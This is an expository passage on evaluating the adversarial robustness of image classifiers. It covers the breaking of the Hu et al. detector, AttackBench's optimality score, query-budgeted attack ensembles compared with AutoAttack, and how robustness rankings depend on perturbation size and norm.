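A large difference between two losses is another reason to inspect a search. Tramèr and colleagues found one in a 2019 paper by Hu and colleagues, who had built a detector for adversarial examples. The detector accepts an input as genuine only if it passes two tests:

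- Random noise barely changes the predicted probabilities.
- A gradient search can change the predicted class within a set number of steps.

An adversarial example just past the boundary tends to fail the first test, and one far past it tends to fail the second.

Hu and colleagues attacked their own defence with projected gradient descent. With a perturbation limit of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time using cross-entropy and over 32% using the logit margin. Switching between these losses usually changes the success rate by a few percentage points at most, so this gap led Tramèr and colleagues to read the code. The standard L∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient, but this code used the raw gradient, so it took small steps when the gradient was small.

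The cross-entropy gradient can have a length of 10⁻⁵ or less where the classifier is confident and nearly 1 where two classes almost tie. The length of the margin's gradient usually varies by no more than a factor of ten. If the logits in the three-class example were ten times as large, a cross-entropy search from the origin with a step size of 0.1 would need about 12 million steps to reach the boundary using the raw gradient, but six using only the signs of the gradient's components.

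So the difference between the losses came from the attack code and did not show that the defence resisted cross-entropy. It also exposed a weakness in the defence, because the detector's second test counted steps with the same kind of code. The count was meant to indicate the distance to the boundary, but with raw gradients it also depends heavily on the classifier's confidence. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the signs of the gradients. Hu and colleagues told them the omission was deliberate.

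To break the defence, Tramèr and colleagues first made a high-confidence adversarial example with 100 steps, using the signs of the gradient. They then searched the straight line back to the original image for a point that passed both tests. Trying 1,000 points on the line was slow and sometimes failed, because the right point could be less than a ten-thousandth of the way from the original. Bisection worked better: they moved closer to the boundary if a point resisted noise but took too many steps, and away from it if the point took few steps but didn't resist noise. The printed update rules swap these two directions. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

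### AttackBench and robustness curves

A search that works may still be much weaker than others. Papers that introduce attacks often test them with networks, step counts and measures of success that differ from paper to paper. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks through a common test. Its software counts each forward or backward pass through the network as a query and stops the attack when it reaches a limit. It also keeps the best adversarial example from the whole run, whatever the attack returns. Different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, and the tests exposed five programming errors.

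AttackBench compares attacks by their robustness curves, which show the share of test inputs the classifier still classifies correctly at each maximum perturbation size. Each curve starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy and falls as the maximum grows, and a stronger attack gives a lower curve.

The reference curve uses the shortest perturbation that any attack in the test found for each image. Let ε₀ be the limit at which this curve reaches zero, a₀ the ordinary accuracy, S the area under one attack's curve up to ε₀, and S* the area under the reference curve. The attack's optimality is

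(a₀ε₀ − S) / (a₀ε₀ − S*)

An attack's optimality is 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it finds no errors below ε₀. Suppose the classifier gets two images right, and the shortest known perturbations are 0.5 and 1. Then ε₀ is 1 and the reference area S* is 0.75. An attack that finds perturbations of 0.6 and 1.2 has an area of 0.8, so its optimality is 0.2/0.25, or 80%. Cinà and colleagues average this score over several networks so that an attack can't rank highly by doing well on only one.

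### Ensembles with a fixed number of queries

AttackBench scores attacks one at a time, but different attacks often succeed on different images. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use its score to choose combinations. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks:

- ALMA, DDN and FMN.
- PDPGD and PDGD, which adjust the perturbation and a penalty weight together.
- σ-zero, for the L0 norm.
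- APGD_min, a new version of Croce and Hein's automatic search that starts with the first-order distance estimate as its radius and then adjusts the radius as FMN does.

Not every attack works in every norm. Each attack has an ordinary run and nine runs aimed at the highest-scoring wrong classes, and most also have five random restarts. Each run can use at most 1,000 queries.

The experiments covered 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The ensembles were chosen using 17 of the networks and tested on the other 13. The selection starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever run adds the most optimality per query. It produces ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each extending the one before. Average optimality on the 13 held-out networks was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the other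 17, so the choices carried over well.

Runs against separate rivals received 5,200 of the 12,000 queries for L0 and 4,700 for L2, but only 100 for L∞ and none for L1. The small L∞ share is surprising because Croce and Hein had success with separate rivals in that norm. One possible reason is that these runs had to start with the highest-scoring wrong class, which an ordinary search already tends to target.

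The table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks. The last two columns count the networks on which the largest ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack, first over the whole curve and then at the standard limit for that norm. The AutoAttack averages are calculated from the paper's figures for individual networks.

| Norm | Optimality, AutoAttack | Optimality, 4,000 queries | Optimality, 12,000 queries | Whole curve | Standard limit |
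|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.83% | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 97.14% | 98.83% | 99.56% | 12 | 13 |
| L∞ | 99.23% | 99.29% | 99.57% | 10 | 5 |

The advantage is clearest in L2, where even the smallest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard limit on all 13 networks. With 12,000 queries, accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average in L2 and 0.6 points lower in L1. In L∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average at the standard limit, and one of the ensemble's five successes was a tie at 0% accuracy. AutoAttack has no L0 version, and the largest ensemble's optimality in that norm was between 98.1% and 99.8%.

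The comparison over whole curves is less direct. AutoAttack tests one limit at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten limits and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls steeply and then levels off, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. AutoAttack also used fewer queries at the standard limit, between 192 and 7,006 per image depending on the network and norm, compared with a fixed 12,000 for the largest ensemble. But a single ensemble run gives the whole curve, while AutoAttack needs a new run for each limit.

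### Rankings that depend on the perturbation size

Which of two networks is more robust can depend on the perturbation limit. With an L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network trained against L∞ attacks kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 58.9% for one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, but the order reversed at larger limits. Across the L2 limits that Scionis and colleagues tried, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. In L∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places, although only one pair swapped beyond the standard limit.

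To rank networks without choosing a limit, they divide the area under each network's curve by the area under a composite curve built from the most robust network for each image. The ranking depends heavily on the norm. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first in L∞ came 16th in L2, and the one that ranked first in L1 came 16th in L∞. A single area also doesn't show where the curves cross, so the small-perturbation part of the curve is more useful to anyone who cares mainly about small perturbations.

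Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new network with an established one. Because more queries can only lower a curve, they say that one can reject the new network at once if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established network's curve after 12,000. The new network's curve would then also be lower under the 12,000-query ensemble. The new network could still be the more robust of the two, because the established network's curve is also only an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

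The results also depend on the test images. Xie and colleagues report that the robustness of ImageNet networks differs significantly between the usual small test set and a million images from another source.

### Optimal only within the pool

An optimality of 99% means that an attack came close to the best result among the attacks tested. If every attack started at the origin of the three-class example and followed the strongest rival, the reference distance would be 1, and each attack could score 100% even though the true distance is 0.5.

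The same problem arises if a defence disrupts gradients. All seven attacks in the *Adversarial Frontiers* pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues say that their method doesn't faithfully evaluate such defences. AutoAttack includes one attack that doesn't use gradients, but that isn't always enough. AutoAttack had been run on four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. It only partly succeeded against two of them, while attacks designed for each defence broke both completely.
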